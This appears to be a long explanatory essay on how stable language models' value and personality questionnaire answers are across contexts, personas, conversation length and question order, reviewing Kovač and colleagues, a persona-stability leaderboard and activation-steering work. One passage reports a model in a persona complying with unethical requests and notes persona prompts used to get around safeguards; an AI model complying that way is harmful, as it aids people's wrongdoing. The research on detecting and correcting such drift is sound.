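Kovač and colleagues left out Cohen's d in their 2024 study. They tested models from six families: LLaMa-2 (Meta), Mistral and Mixtral (both Mistral AI), Phi (Microsoft), Qwen (Alibaba), and GPT-3.5 (OpenAI). Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and others were trained further to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

The five topics stayed the same, but each model now talked to a second copy of itself, which played the human user and had to reply in one sentence. After three generated messages, the researchers gave the model the questionnaire item. They repeated this 50 times per topic with newly generated conversations, so the results no longer depended on one transcript.

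When each model writes its own conversation, a weak model may answer the questionnaire after a rambling or broken exchange. Differences between the models therefore reflect both how sensitive they are to context and what context they were given.

Without a persona, the ipsative correlation between topics was highest for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 0.84. A compressed version of the same model, which stores its parameters less precisely, reached 0.82. Qwen-72B followed with 0.73 and Zephyr with 0.62. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the chat version of LLaMa-2-70B were much lower, at 0.48 and 0.47. Phi-2 had 0.30, and Qwen-7B and the base version of LLaMa-2-70B had 0.18 and 0.17.

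Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than its base model. For LLaMa-2-70B, the figure rose from 0.17 to 0.47. This fits the suspicion that some of the low figures have little to do with the conversation topic, such as chess or jokes. A base model that hardly understands the task may answer mostly by the position or letter of the options, so its profile will change from run to run even if the topic stays the same. Testing this would require the correlation between two runs on the same topic with different option orders. If that were also 0.20, the change of topic would not explain the low figure. The study doesn't include this baseline, so a low figure doesn't establish that the conversation caused the instability, though it is still evidence against using the questionnaire on that model.

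The missing baseline matters less for the best models. Mixtral's priorities stayed largely in the same order across five topics, whatever caused the remaining variation. So even among the models of early 2024, not all were as context-dependent as ChatGPT was with C++ or the joke.

### Sixty characters from Tolkien

Mixtral did much worse when it had to simulate many different people. Kovač and colleagues told each model to be one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 famous people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Stalin. They added some villains and female characters to the Tolkien list by hand to make it more varied. After a conversation on one of the five topics, each simulated person filled in the PVQ-40. The researchers then checked whether the simulated people ranked in the same order on each value from topic to topic, for example whether Sauron still valued power more than Gandalf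 did. They averaged the correlation over the ten values, all pairs of topics and five repetitions. The Tolkien characters alone required 60,000 queries per model.

| Model | Tolkien characters | Famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, compressed | 0.30 | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.28 | |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.20 | |
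| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.15 | |

The table includes only figures the study gives as numbers. The LLaMa-2 and Phi models were lower still. Compression reduced Mixtral's stability by almost a third here, although it had hardly affected the model's own profile.

The models still followed their instructions to some extent. On a two-dimensional map of all of Mixtral's scores, the good characters lay on one side, the evil ones on the other and the more ambiguous ones in between. The broad differences between characters remained after a change of topic, though much of the finer order was lost.

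With 14 topics instead of five, and only one repetition, the correlations were somewhat lower, averaging 0.334 for Mixtral and 0.215 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They were lowest for the topics with the longest opening messages.

This suggested that length was a problem, so Kovač and colleagues tested longer conversations using Mixtral and the Tolkien characters. Rank-order stability was 0.42 after 3 generated messages and fell steadily as the conversations grew, to 0.166 after 35 messages and about 0.16 after 43. Because of the cost, this part of the study covers one model, one set of characters and one repetition. The decline is probably too steep to be due to chance, but its exact shape could differ for another model.

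Over the same conversations, ipsative stability did not fall, and after 43 messages it even rose. A drift towards the model's neutral profile can explain both results. The researchers estimated this profile by giving Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation. As the conversations got longer, the characters' profiles, including Gandalf's and Sauron's, became more similar to it.

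An example with invented numbers shows how this produces both results. Suppose Sauron, Boromir and Gandalf score 1.5, 0.0 and −1.5 on power after a short chat about chess, and 1.3, 0.2 and −1.4 after a short chat about jokes. The correlation is 0.99. After long chats about the same topics, they score −0.8, −0.9 and −1.0 for chess and −1.0, −0.8 and −0.9 for jokes. No score differs by more than 0.2 between topics in either comparison, but the second correlation is −0.5 because the three characters' scores are now almost the same. Each character's ten values stay in nearly the same order from topic to topic, since that order is now close to the neutral one.

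Rank-order stability therefore dropped because the personas had faded, not because long conversations made Mixtral more sensitive to their topics. Fading is the worse problem for someone simulating a population, because sixty respondents who all have the assistant's priorities can each look consistent when checked individually.

The topic of conversation still affected the order of the characters. The researchers also compared the characters' order before any conversation with their order afterwards. As conversations grew longer, the orders moved away from the original one and even further away from each other, so each topic was changing the order in a different way.

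### Is the comparison with people fair?

According to Kovač and colleagues, comparing these figures with the human ones favours the models, because the people had years of development between questionnaires and the models had only a change of topic. The people were also aged 10 or 20 at the start, when values are still forming, while Gandalf and Gandhi are settled characters. The researchers therefore conclude that a model scoring below the human figures has "subhuman value stability", but they don't take a higher score, such as Mixtral's without a persona, as showing that a model matches people. All 21 models scored below the human figures when they simulated personas. Even Mixtral's 0.50 was lower than the children's 0.57 and the young adults' 0.66.

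Both of their reasons are good, and there is a third they don't mention. The Tolkien list includes both heroes and villains by design, and correlations are higher in a varied group.

In other ways, however, the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The children's 0.57 is corrected for measurement error, while the models' figures are not. Without that correction, it might be as low as 0.36. People also see the answer options in the same order each time, while the models got them in random order, which adds error to their scores.

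The claim that the characters are well established is also false for some of the sixty. Gandalf is famous, but Tolkien wrote very little about Lungorthin and Thuringwethil. If a model's training data contains little more than a character's name, the model has to make up the rest, and it may do so differently each time. Qwen-72B's stability nearly doubled when it simulated famous people instead, as we would expect if limited information about the characters was part of the difficulty.

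The tasks also differed, because each person in the human studies answered as themselves, while each model played fifty or sixty roles. The natural comparison would be an actor who fills in the questionnaire as Sauron, talks about grammar for a while in character, and fills it in again, but the study included no human data of that kind.

Despite these points, the result still holds for most of the models. GPT-3.5's 0.15 to 0.20 is so far below the children's figure that no plausible correction would make them equal. It is uncertain whether Mixtral and Qwen-72B, when simulating famous people, were less stable than ten-year-olds followed for two years.

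### Newer models

Persona stability has improved a lot since then, at least among models with publicly available weights. The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, run by the same research group, Flowers Team, listed 31 such models in August 2026. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 0.813 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.810 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.809 |
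| Mistral-Large-Instruct, July 2024 | 0.779 |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct, November 2024 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.679 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.497 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.281 |
| phi-4 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.026 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones because the test is now harder. Flowers Team created fifty new personas and much longer contexts, most of which begin with a Reddit post and are up to 6,000 tokens long. Mixtral, the best model in 2024, now scores 0.281, and Mistral-7B-Instruct has dropped from 0.28 to almost zero.

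Previously, all the personas discussed the same topic, and a shift they all shared left their order unchanged. Now each persona usually also has its own conversation. If one has read about car repairs and another about a divorce, their scores can move apart or switch order.

Under these stricter conditions, the best open models reach the level of the Swedish soldiers (0.82), so the large improvement since Mixtral is real. It hasn't been steady, though. Llama-4-Scout scores well below the older Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B scores below Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the later Mistral-Large version is less stable than the earlier one.

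Stability seems to depend on model size more clearly than it did in 2024, when Kovač and colleagues found no firm pattern. In the Qwen2.5-VL series, it rises from 0.060 with 3 billion parameters to 0.286 with 7 billion and 0.813 with 72 billion. It also rises in the Llama 3 models, from 0.018 for the smallest to about 0.8 for those with 70 billion. But it barely changes in the Qwen3 models, from 0.660 with 4 billion to 0.679 with 235 billion.

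Unrelated text can still badly affect a questionnaire, as the detailed results for phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, show. Flowers Team use the comparative fit index to report how well the answers fit the structure that Schwartz's theory predicts, in which items about the same value go together. An index above 0.90 counts as acceptable. Phi-4 had an index of 0.828 with no conversation, 0.750 after the shortest Reddit posts, 0.615 after somewhat longer ones, and between 0 and 0.19 after the three longest sets. After a conversation about grammar, it was 0.137. When the fit is this poor, the ten scores can't be read as measures of the ten values, however stable they are. Even the best model on the leaderboard averages only 0.845 across contexts.

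The leaderboard has no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its newest entries date from 2025. It measures only whether simulated people keep their order relative to one another, not ipsative stability. It also doesn't test models without a persona, which is how most people use them.

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the original experiments on the frontier models of 2026. No published figure shows whether a chat about chess or a C++ file still shifts the value profile of an ordinary assistant without a persona, as it shifted ChatGPT's in 2023. The progress on personas gives some reason to expect smaller effects, but in Mixtral the stability of personas didn't match the stability of the default profile, so we can't infer one from the other.

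*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) comes close to this question with newer models and a different questionnaire. It had five models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Claude model, play patients and fill in a standard questionnaire about eating-disorder symptoms. Scores were very stable between separate conversations. Over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges, they rose in four of the five models, by between 0.08 points (DeepSeek) and 0.22 points (Gemini) on a scale from 0 to 6. These shifts were statistically reliable, with 20 runs per condition, but small compared with the 0.6 to 0.8 points estimated for a change of format with ChatGPT.

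These simulated patients' reported symptoms became slightly more severe, whereas Mixtral's characters had drifted towards a neutral assistant, a change that might have made the patients seem healthier. The patients' scores agreed closely between runs but were inaccurate from the start. They were above the true values of the published cases, and the gap was widest for the milder cases.

*Stable Personas* (2026) compared the self-reports of simulated people at turns 6, 12 and 18 of a conversation. In the condition that didn't specify how strongly to express the persona, GPT 5.1's average changed by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, Claude's by 1.0 and Gemini's by 3.2. Runs of the same model typically differed by 1 to 2 points for GPT 5.1 and Claude, and by about 4 for Gemini, so most of these changes are no larger than the usual variation between runs. This is again reassuring about newer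 models, although the personas could have changed a lot before turn 6.

*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports models' personality scores before and after they are given scenarios such as losing a job. Its prompts tell the model to take the scenario into account, so the changes are responses to an instruction and can't show how unrelated text affects scores.

*Don't Ask* (2026) tracked eight models over ten turns of conversation using probes, which are measurements computed from a model's internal activity rather than from its answers. On average, the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations and the impulsivity probe rose by 0.64. Most of each change came between the first turn and the second, which suggests that the early part of a conversation deserves more attention than it has had. From turn 2 to turn 10, wellbeing fell by only 0.17 and impulsivity rose by only 0.14. Interest fell more gradually,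 by 0.51 overall and 0.33 after turn 2.

Questionnaire scores may not change in the same way as probe results. If they do follow a similar course, a study that compares turn 6 with turn 18 would miss the largest change. A questionnaire given at the very start of a session, as in most published work, would also measure a state that changes after the first exchange with a user.

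## Why unrelated text changes a model's answers

A joke or a C++ file could change a model's value scores in at least three ways. The text may lead the model to answer from another perspective, with different but consistent values. It may draw the model away from the helpful assistant its developer trained it to play. Or it may make the model worse at the task, so its answers depend less on the items' content. All three explanations can be partly true, but they predict different patterns in the data.

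| Explanation | The ten value scores | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Another perspective | Keep their spread; neighbouring values rise and fall together | The same text produces the same profile each time |
| Drift from the assistant | Keep their spread; move away from the assistant's usual priorities | Emotional conversations have a large effect, and practical tasks reverse it |
| Degraded answers | Move towards zero or become erratic | The order of the answer options matters more |

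Some questionnaires should react to recent events, so a shift in their scores needs no special explanation. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has two 20-item scales, each scored from 20 to 80. According to *Peripheral complement C3 and C4 are associated with clinical features of schizophrenia*, a clinical study that used the inventory, the state scale measures how anxious people feel at that moment, and the trait scale measures how anxious they are in general. State scores can change within an hour or so. In *Estimation of the Cognitive Functioning of the Elderly by AI Agents*, they fell slightly after a conversation with a person or an AI agent and rose after a test of mental functioning. State scores at the start were almost unrelated to those after the test (r = .08).

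A correlation of .08 would be disastrous for a value questionnaire, but a state scale is meant to vary with circumstances. If a model scores higher on state anxiety after reading an account of a traumatic event, the score has responded to relevant text, whereas a change in values after a game of chess is a response to irrelevant text. Giving the model the trait scale as well would be more informative. If both scores rose equally, the model's answers would not distinguish "right now" from "in general", and neither scale would be measuring what it is meant to.

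### One model, many perspectives

Kovač and colleagues propose thinking of a language model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual. The term comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle is in a superposition of states until a measurement yields one of them. Similarly, a model can simulate many perspectives, and the prompt brings out one. They attribute this to training data written by people and communities with very different values. On this view, there is no neutral way to ask a model about its values, since even the language of the questionnaire favours some perspectives over others.

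Two older accounts are similar. According to Kovač and colleagues' summary, Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a language model as modelling agents, such as the likely writer of a text and the people mentioned in it, without being an agent itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a role that it never fully settles on. The paper compares this to twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it. An honest player picks an object at the start, but a model need not pick one, and each answer only narrows the set of objects that fit all its answers so far. Similarly, its role in a conversation is a set of possible characters that shrinks as the text grows.

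*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that when a human plays a role, as an actor does, we can always speak of the person behind it, but that nothing in a language model corresponds to that person. If this is right, a questionnaire meant to get past the role to the model's real values has nothing to measure. This philosophical claim doesn't imply that a model's answers will change, though, because a model without a self could still give the same answers after every conversation.

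Kovač and colleagues' notion of a perspective is broader than a role, because it doesn't need a character. Their examples are a log file, which a computer writes automatically, and program code that thousands of people wrote. Neither expresses one person's outlook, but each makes some continuations more likely than others. In the C++ version of the questionnaire, the model has to complete a program by choosing one of six options. Much of the similar code in its training data will come from tests and examples, where any valid option would do. If the model continues the program as it would a test or an example, nothing favors the option that suits a kind or an ambitious person.

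But the account is so broad that it is hard to refute. If code counts as a perspective without values, then so does a flat profile, and every possible result confirms the account. It makes a testable prediction only if we add that the new answers should fit together, as those of a person with different values would.

### Choosing the perspective on purpose

If the context selects a perspective, a prompt that describes one should select it deliberately. Kovač and colleagues call the degree to which this works perspective controllability. They told models to be a person who attaches great importance to certain values, for example power and achievement, and then gave them the questionnaire. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the controllability for a prompt P is

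C(P) = mean score of the values named in P − mean score of all the other values

Suppose that after this prompt a model scores 0.9 on power, 0.8 on achievement, and an average of 0.25 on the other eight values. Then C(P) = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. A model's overall controllability is the average of C(P) over four such prompts, one for each broad group of Schwartz's values. A model that ignored the prompts would have a controllability of about 0.

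The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.68, when the researchers put the instruction in the system message (the part of the prompt reserved for the developer) and addressed the model as "you". GPT-4 reached 0.52 and OpenAssistant 0.20, while the smallest GPT-3 models scored near zero. Control was weaker on the other questionnaires, with no model exceeding 0.28 on cultural values or 0.40 on the Big Five. No single wording of the instruction worked best for all models.

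Across the six models that Kovač and colleagues compared on text formats, the correlation between controllability and ipsative stability is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. So although the model that followed these instructions best is also the one whose profile changed so much in C++, the comparison gives little evidence that the same sensitivity to context causes both.

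High controllability is also weak evidence that a model can adopt a whole perspective. The prompts name the target values, so a model could score well just by matching words in the prompt with words in the items. A better test would measure how the values that the prompt leaves out change.

### The default character and its drift

Models have a recognisable default perspective when nobody asks for one, which the superposition account does little to explain. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, reports that models tend to score high on universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and low on power and achievement. This profile resembles the helpful assistant that developers aim for in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) combines this default with the superposition account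 by treating the assistant as the default within a distribution over characters.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. For every role they collected 1,200 answers, from 240 questions and five wordings of the instruction. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, and averaged them over the answers in which the model really played the role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

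v = mean activation as the assistant − mean activation over all roles

To find out how assistant-like a later answer is, they project its activation onto v, which gives a single number.

Such a difference can always be computed, so it matters that a second method, principal component analysis, gave nearly the same direction. It finds the directions in which the roles differ most, without using information about which point is the assistant. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the assistant almost at the latter end.

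The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever of three models played the user. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous answer. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, although the earlier conversation shapes that message.

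Lu and colleagues gave no value questionnaire, so applying their results to value scores takes some inference. Practical tasks kept their models in the assistant role, and chess moves and grammar corrections are practical tasks. A questionnaire item that follows them also becomes the latest message, which should further weaken the influence of the earlier chat. Drift from the assistant role is therefore an unlikely explanation for differences between chess and grammar. It is more plausible for the joke, because models drifted when asked to write in a particular voice or pressed to reflect on their own nature, and the published joke conversation includes a remark about being an AI chatbot without personal needs. But a poem also calls for a voice, and the profile after the poem hardly differed from the one after grammar.

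The default character explains another result much better. In long conversations, Mixtral's Tolkien characters all moved towards the profile the model had with no persona. Lu and colleagues describe something similar in Qwen, which they told to play a broker who deals in inside information. The model began far from the assistant end of the axis but moved back towards it as the user asked for ordinary explanations. It had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but by then it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. There may also be a simpler mechanism. Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that gave GPT-3 the dark-trait test) found that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation grows, so the instruction to be Gandalf may lose its influence and leave the model with its default character. The two mechanisms are compatible, and Mixtral's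 questionnaire scores can't separate them.

Lu and colleagues also developed an intervention that could test whether drift causes a change in scores. They set a minimum τ for the position on the axis and correct any activation h that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, with v scaled to length 1. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already above 5, the formula changes nothing. In their experiments, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, with no loss on tests of ability. Researchers could give a model the PVQ-40 after a joke, with and without the correction. If the correction restored the usual profile, drift would be the likely cause of the changed answers. If it made no difference, we could look for another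 cause.

Their three models are fairly small by current standards, and none reasons before answering. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study far more models but examine only their answers. They asked 106 models questions about values in 625 scenarios that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Each model's answers clustered around its own centre, and instruction tuning made the clusters tighter. Answers about power, stimulation and hedonism changed most between scenarios, while those about universalism and benevolence barely changed.

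This fits a default character with some firmly held priorities and some loose ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer generations have tighter clusters, but their figures are mixed: the dispersion is 0.099 for GPT-3.5-turbo, but 0.150 for GPT-5 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their scenarios were designed to be relevant to values, so a change in the answers may be reasonable, and the study doesn't show how firm the default is after unrelated text such as a chat about chess.

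### When the answers just get worse

Suppose that an odd format makes a model attend less to the content of the items, as may have happened to ChatGPT in C++. Its strong preferences then shrink, while the random part of its answers remains. We can write a new score as k·t + e, where t is the score in the ordinary format, k is the fraction of the preference that survives, and e is noise. If the ten scores t have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of n, the correlation between the old profile and the new one is about

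r = k·s / √(k²·s² + n²)

With s = 1 and n = 0.3, the correlation is 0.96 when k = 1 and 0.32 when k = 0.1. In the second case, the noise mostly hides what is left of the old priorities. A low ipsative correlation can mean either that the values have changed order or that the profile has flattened. To tell which, researchers need to check how widely the ten scores are spread.

Researchers can also check whether the scores still relate to one another as Schwartz's theory predicts. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, did this for six models with a later questionnaire that has 57 items and measures 19 values. They gave the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. One prompt contained only the instructions. The others told the model to answer as someone with a certain name, as someone of a certain age and occupation, as a character it had made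 up, or as someone who cares about one particular thing, such as obeying all rules and laws. They call the last type a value anchor.

For each prompt, the researchers drew a map on which values lie close together if their scores tend to rise and fall together. For people, this map roughly reproduces Schwartz's circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to match the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching points. A total of 0 would be a perfect match. The table shows the results with randomness in the models' answers switched off.

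| Model | Instructions only | Name | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The poor match with instructions alone doesn't necessarily mean that the default answers are incoherent. Rozen and colleagues report that the answers either hardly varied between runs or were inconsistent for the same value. When answers hardly vary, there is almost nothing to correlate, so the map will look wrong even if the answers are sensible.

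The value anchors are the clearest example of a coherent change. The value named in the prompt received the highest score, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and the values on the opposite side scored lowest. Plotted around the circle, the scores followed a sine wave in nearly all the models. The prompt mentioned only one value, but the scores for the others changed to fit it, so the models did more than match words. Some of this consistency may come from the models matching their earlier answers, though, since they saw all 57 items at once.

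Rozen and colleagues changed the persona but not the surrounding text, so they didn't test whether models' answers still fit Schwartz's structure after a chat about grammar. In the leaderboard results, Phi-4's answers no longer fit it after such a chat, which is the clearest case of unrelated text degrading the answers.

### The shape of a shift

The table uses the sine wave to re-examine the original ChatGPT experiments. If a text moves the model to another coherent perspective, the changes in the ten scores should form a wave around the circle. The analysis uses effect sizes that Kovač and colleagues published and spaces the ten values evenly. The second column gives the share of the variation among the ten changes that a single wave explains. For random changes, this share would average 22%. The last two columns give the ipsative correlation and its range over the 50 orders of the answer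 options.

| Change of context | Explained by one wave | Values that rise / fall | Correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel → heavy metal | 88% | Stimulation / tradition | 0.77 | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| Gospel → jazz | 89% | Stimulation / tradition | 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| Chess → grammar | 77% | Conformity, security / stimulation | 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.95 |
| Chess → joke | 82% | Achievement, power / universalism | 0.48 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
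| Chat → C++ | 58% | Power / self-direction, benevolence | 0.05 | −0.61 to 0.50 |

The calculation is rough, because Cohen's d divides each change by a different spread and real values are not evenly spaced. Still, the results for the music paragraphs and the grammar chat fit a change of perspective well. Correcting grammar means applying rules, and after the grammar chat the scores for conformity and security rose while stimulation fell. Flattening can't easily explain this, since it would lower conformity and security if they started high, as they usually do in language models. The profiles also stayed similar overall, so the text seems to have shifted the default priorities without replacing them. This explanation makes the effect look less mysterious, but it also suggests that a chat about grammar may not be entirely unrelated to conformity.

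The joke is harder to classify. It shifts the scores away from universalism and towards power and achievement, roughly the reverse of the usual assistant profile. A flatter profile, drift away from the assistant, or a coherent but more selfish perspective would each produce this pattern. The wide range of correlations suggests that the order of the options strongly influenced the answers, which somewhat favours degradation. But only the raw scores would show whether the profile had become flatter.

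For C++ the evidence leans further towards degraded answers. The average correlation between the old and new profiles is close to zero, whereas it would be negative if the code had brought out a character who wanted power and cared little about others. The correlation also ranged from −0.61 to 0.50 depending on the order of the options, while two stable profiles would correlate about equally in any order. Neighbouring values moved in opposite directions, with power rising sharply as security fell. Benevolence and universalism dropped by several standard deviations, though they hardly changed in the social scenarios of Zhang and colleagues, which used other models and another questionnaire.

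Flattening doesn't explain why conformity rose in C++. Conformity usually starts high in language models, so flattening should have lowered it. ChatGPT's starting score might have been lower than usual, or the C++ code might have had another effect besides flattening. Kovač and colleagues published their code, so anyone could rerun the format experiment on a current model. Reporting the spread of the ten scores in each format would show directly whether the profile in C++ is flat.

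## How earlier questions and answers affect later ones

In sequential administration, the text before an item consists largely of other items about values and the model's own answers to them. That text is more relevant to the item than a chat about chess, so it would be odd if it made no difference. People's answers also depend on earlier questions, as the surveys about American and communist reporters showed. For models, we need to know how large the effect is, and whether it makes the answers resemble those of one consistent person or only makes them resemble one another.

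### One answer and the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied the smallest version of the problem, one earlier answer followed by one question. Armstrong used six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For chess, these include whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing every question with every other one about the same thing, in both orders, gives 3,600 pairs. Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters on these pairs. In the main condition, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey.

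For each pair, Armstrong wrote "Yes" into the conversation as the model's first answer, then repeated the run with "No". The two conversations differ in that one word, so any difference in the second answer must come from it. The measure is based on log-odds:

ℓ = ln [P(Yes) / P(No)]

coupling = ℓ(second question, after a first Yes) − ℓ(second question, after a first No)

Suppose a model says chess is physically demanding with probability 0.80 if it has just said that chess is a sport, and 0.60 if it has just said that it isn't. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is the difference between them, 0.98. A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to answer yes to the second question after answering yes to the first than after answering no.

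Log-odds can make trivial changes look large. If the two probabilities were 0.999 and 0.997, the coupling would be 1.10, although no survey result would change. The average change in the probability of a Yes is easier to interpret. It was between 0.06 and 0.22 in 21 of the 22 models and 0.71 in the other, a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

More surprisingly, in 15 of the 19 models with instruction training, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in fewer than half of the pairs. The models did not necessarily contradict themselves, since someone who considers chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong has no human comparison and no standard for how much one answer should affect the next, so the measured coupling mixes reasonable inference with unwarranted carry-over.

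The yes/no format adds another ambiguity. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" is a verdict, a word and usually the last option on the list. Armstrong controlled for the option's position by averaging over two prompts that listed the options in opposite orders, but a model that repeats "no" still repeats both the word and the verdict.

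To see how the first answer reaches the second, Armstrong compared the model's activations just after "Yes" with those just after "No". For each question, the difference between them is a direction in the space of activations, and averaging over many questions gives a shared direction g. The next step is to remove it:

h ← h − ((h · g) − m) · g

Here h is an activation, g is a direction of length 1, and m is the typical projection onto g in ordinary text. If m is 2 and the projection is 7 after a Yes and −1 after a No, the formula sets both projections to 2, so the projection no longer shows which answer the model gave.

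Removing the shared direction, g, across a band of layers left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. When Armstrong grouped the pairs by how confident the model was, at most 17% remained. Removing a random direction left 75% to 106%. The shared direction also carries over between subject areas. When Armstrong edited a single layer, a direction estimated from the other three areas produced nearly all of the effect possible from editing one layer.

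So earlier answers seem to affect later ones more through a general leaning towards yes or no than through a memory of what the model said about chess. Consistent with this, removing the direction in two Qwen3 models reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own, even with the version of the procedure that least damaged other abilities.

How this leaning affects the next answer depends on the next question and, in one model, on the system prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had a positive coupling in 12% of pairs with the survey prompt, but in 81% when Armstrong told it to be a helpful assistant instead. The contributions of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, correlated at −0.31 between the two prompts. The correlation was 0.65 to 0.86 in the five other models Armstrong tested this way. The reversal may therefore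 be rare, but because it can happen, researchers can't safely estimate the carry-over under one prompt and subtract it from scores collected under another.

Armstrong's single-author preprint tested yes/no opinion questions, and none of the models reasoned before answering. Armstrong also inserted the earlier answers, whereas a model filling in a trait questionnaire produces them itself. Trait questionnaires have graded answers and many more items. By the last item of the PVQ-40, the context contains 39 earlier answers, whose effects might add up or cancel out.

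### The same questionnaire in many orders

Kang applied a test from human survey research to language models in *Auditing question-order effects in large language models with the QQ equality* (2026). Wang and colleagues had found in national surveys that the order of two questions hardly changes the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other, a regularity called the QQ equality.

Kang's subtitle mentions a "saturation caveat", and a test like this needs one. The equality holds when the share of mixed answers, one yes and one no, is the same in both question orders. If a model says yes to both questions with near certainty in either order, that share is close to 0 both times and the equality holds, whatever produces the answers. If one of those answers flips when the order changes, the share jumps from 0 to 1 and the equality fails completely. The test is therefore informative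 mainly when the model is undecided. In Armstrong's data, the instruction-trained models gave their preferred answer a probability of at least 0.99 in about two-thirds of the pairs, so for many questions we would learn very little from a pass.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly for personality scales in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They gave 25 open models the Big Five Inventory (44 items) and the Short Dark Triad (27 items), both with five answer options per item, as well as their own adaptations of both for language models. They asked the items one by one in 250 random orders, keeping the earlier items in the context. They always recorded the most probable answer, so random sampling could not contribute to the differences between runs.

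For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of the answers over the 250 orders. It fell as models grew, but stayed above 0.3 points even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation of a trait score that averages nine such items is 0.1 if their shifts are independent and 0.3 if they all shift together.

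Question order affects a large model's answers, but the typical shift may be modest. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", a stronger claim than these figures support. They didn't give people the same items in 250 orders, so we don't know how much less a person's answers would vary.

Some of the variation comes from near-ties, where a small shift in probability changes the most probable answer. The researchers measured uncertainty by perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by its probability, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Items with higher perplexity varied more between orders (ρ = 0.465). But perplexity didn't fall as models grew, so greater certainty doesn't explain why larger models are more consistent.

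Letting the model reason about an item before answering made its answers more variable in most of the comparisons, which also included two Claude models. Perplexity generally fell at the same time, meaning that the models gave their answers higher probability even though those answers differed more from run to run. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then reaches a different conclusion. The reasoning is itself earlier text that affects the answer. The size of the variation isn't comparable with the figure of 0.3, because the researchers drew answers at random in this experiment rather than taking the most probable ones.

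Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context also increased variability, especially in small models. *LLMs and Personalities*, a 2024 workshop abstract, had already reported this and called it unexpected. Some increase is unavoidable, because the order of the items can't affect the answers when each item is asked in a fresh context. But the result still seems to conflict with the idea that a model uses its earlier answers to stay consistent.

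### Consistent within a run, unstable between runs

The conflict disappears once we separate consistency within a run from consistency between runs. Suppose a model has no settled opinion on ten items about the same trait and answers each with a 2 or a 4, with equal probability. If each item is asked in a fresh context, the ten choices are independent, so the average of the ten answers has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, over many runs. Now suppose the model can see its earlier answers and always repeats the first one. Every run then consists of ten 2s or ten 4s, so the answers within each run are perfectly consistent, but the standard deviation of the average between runs rises to 1.

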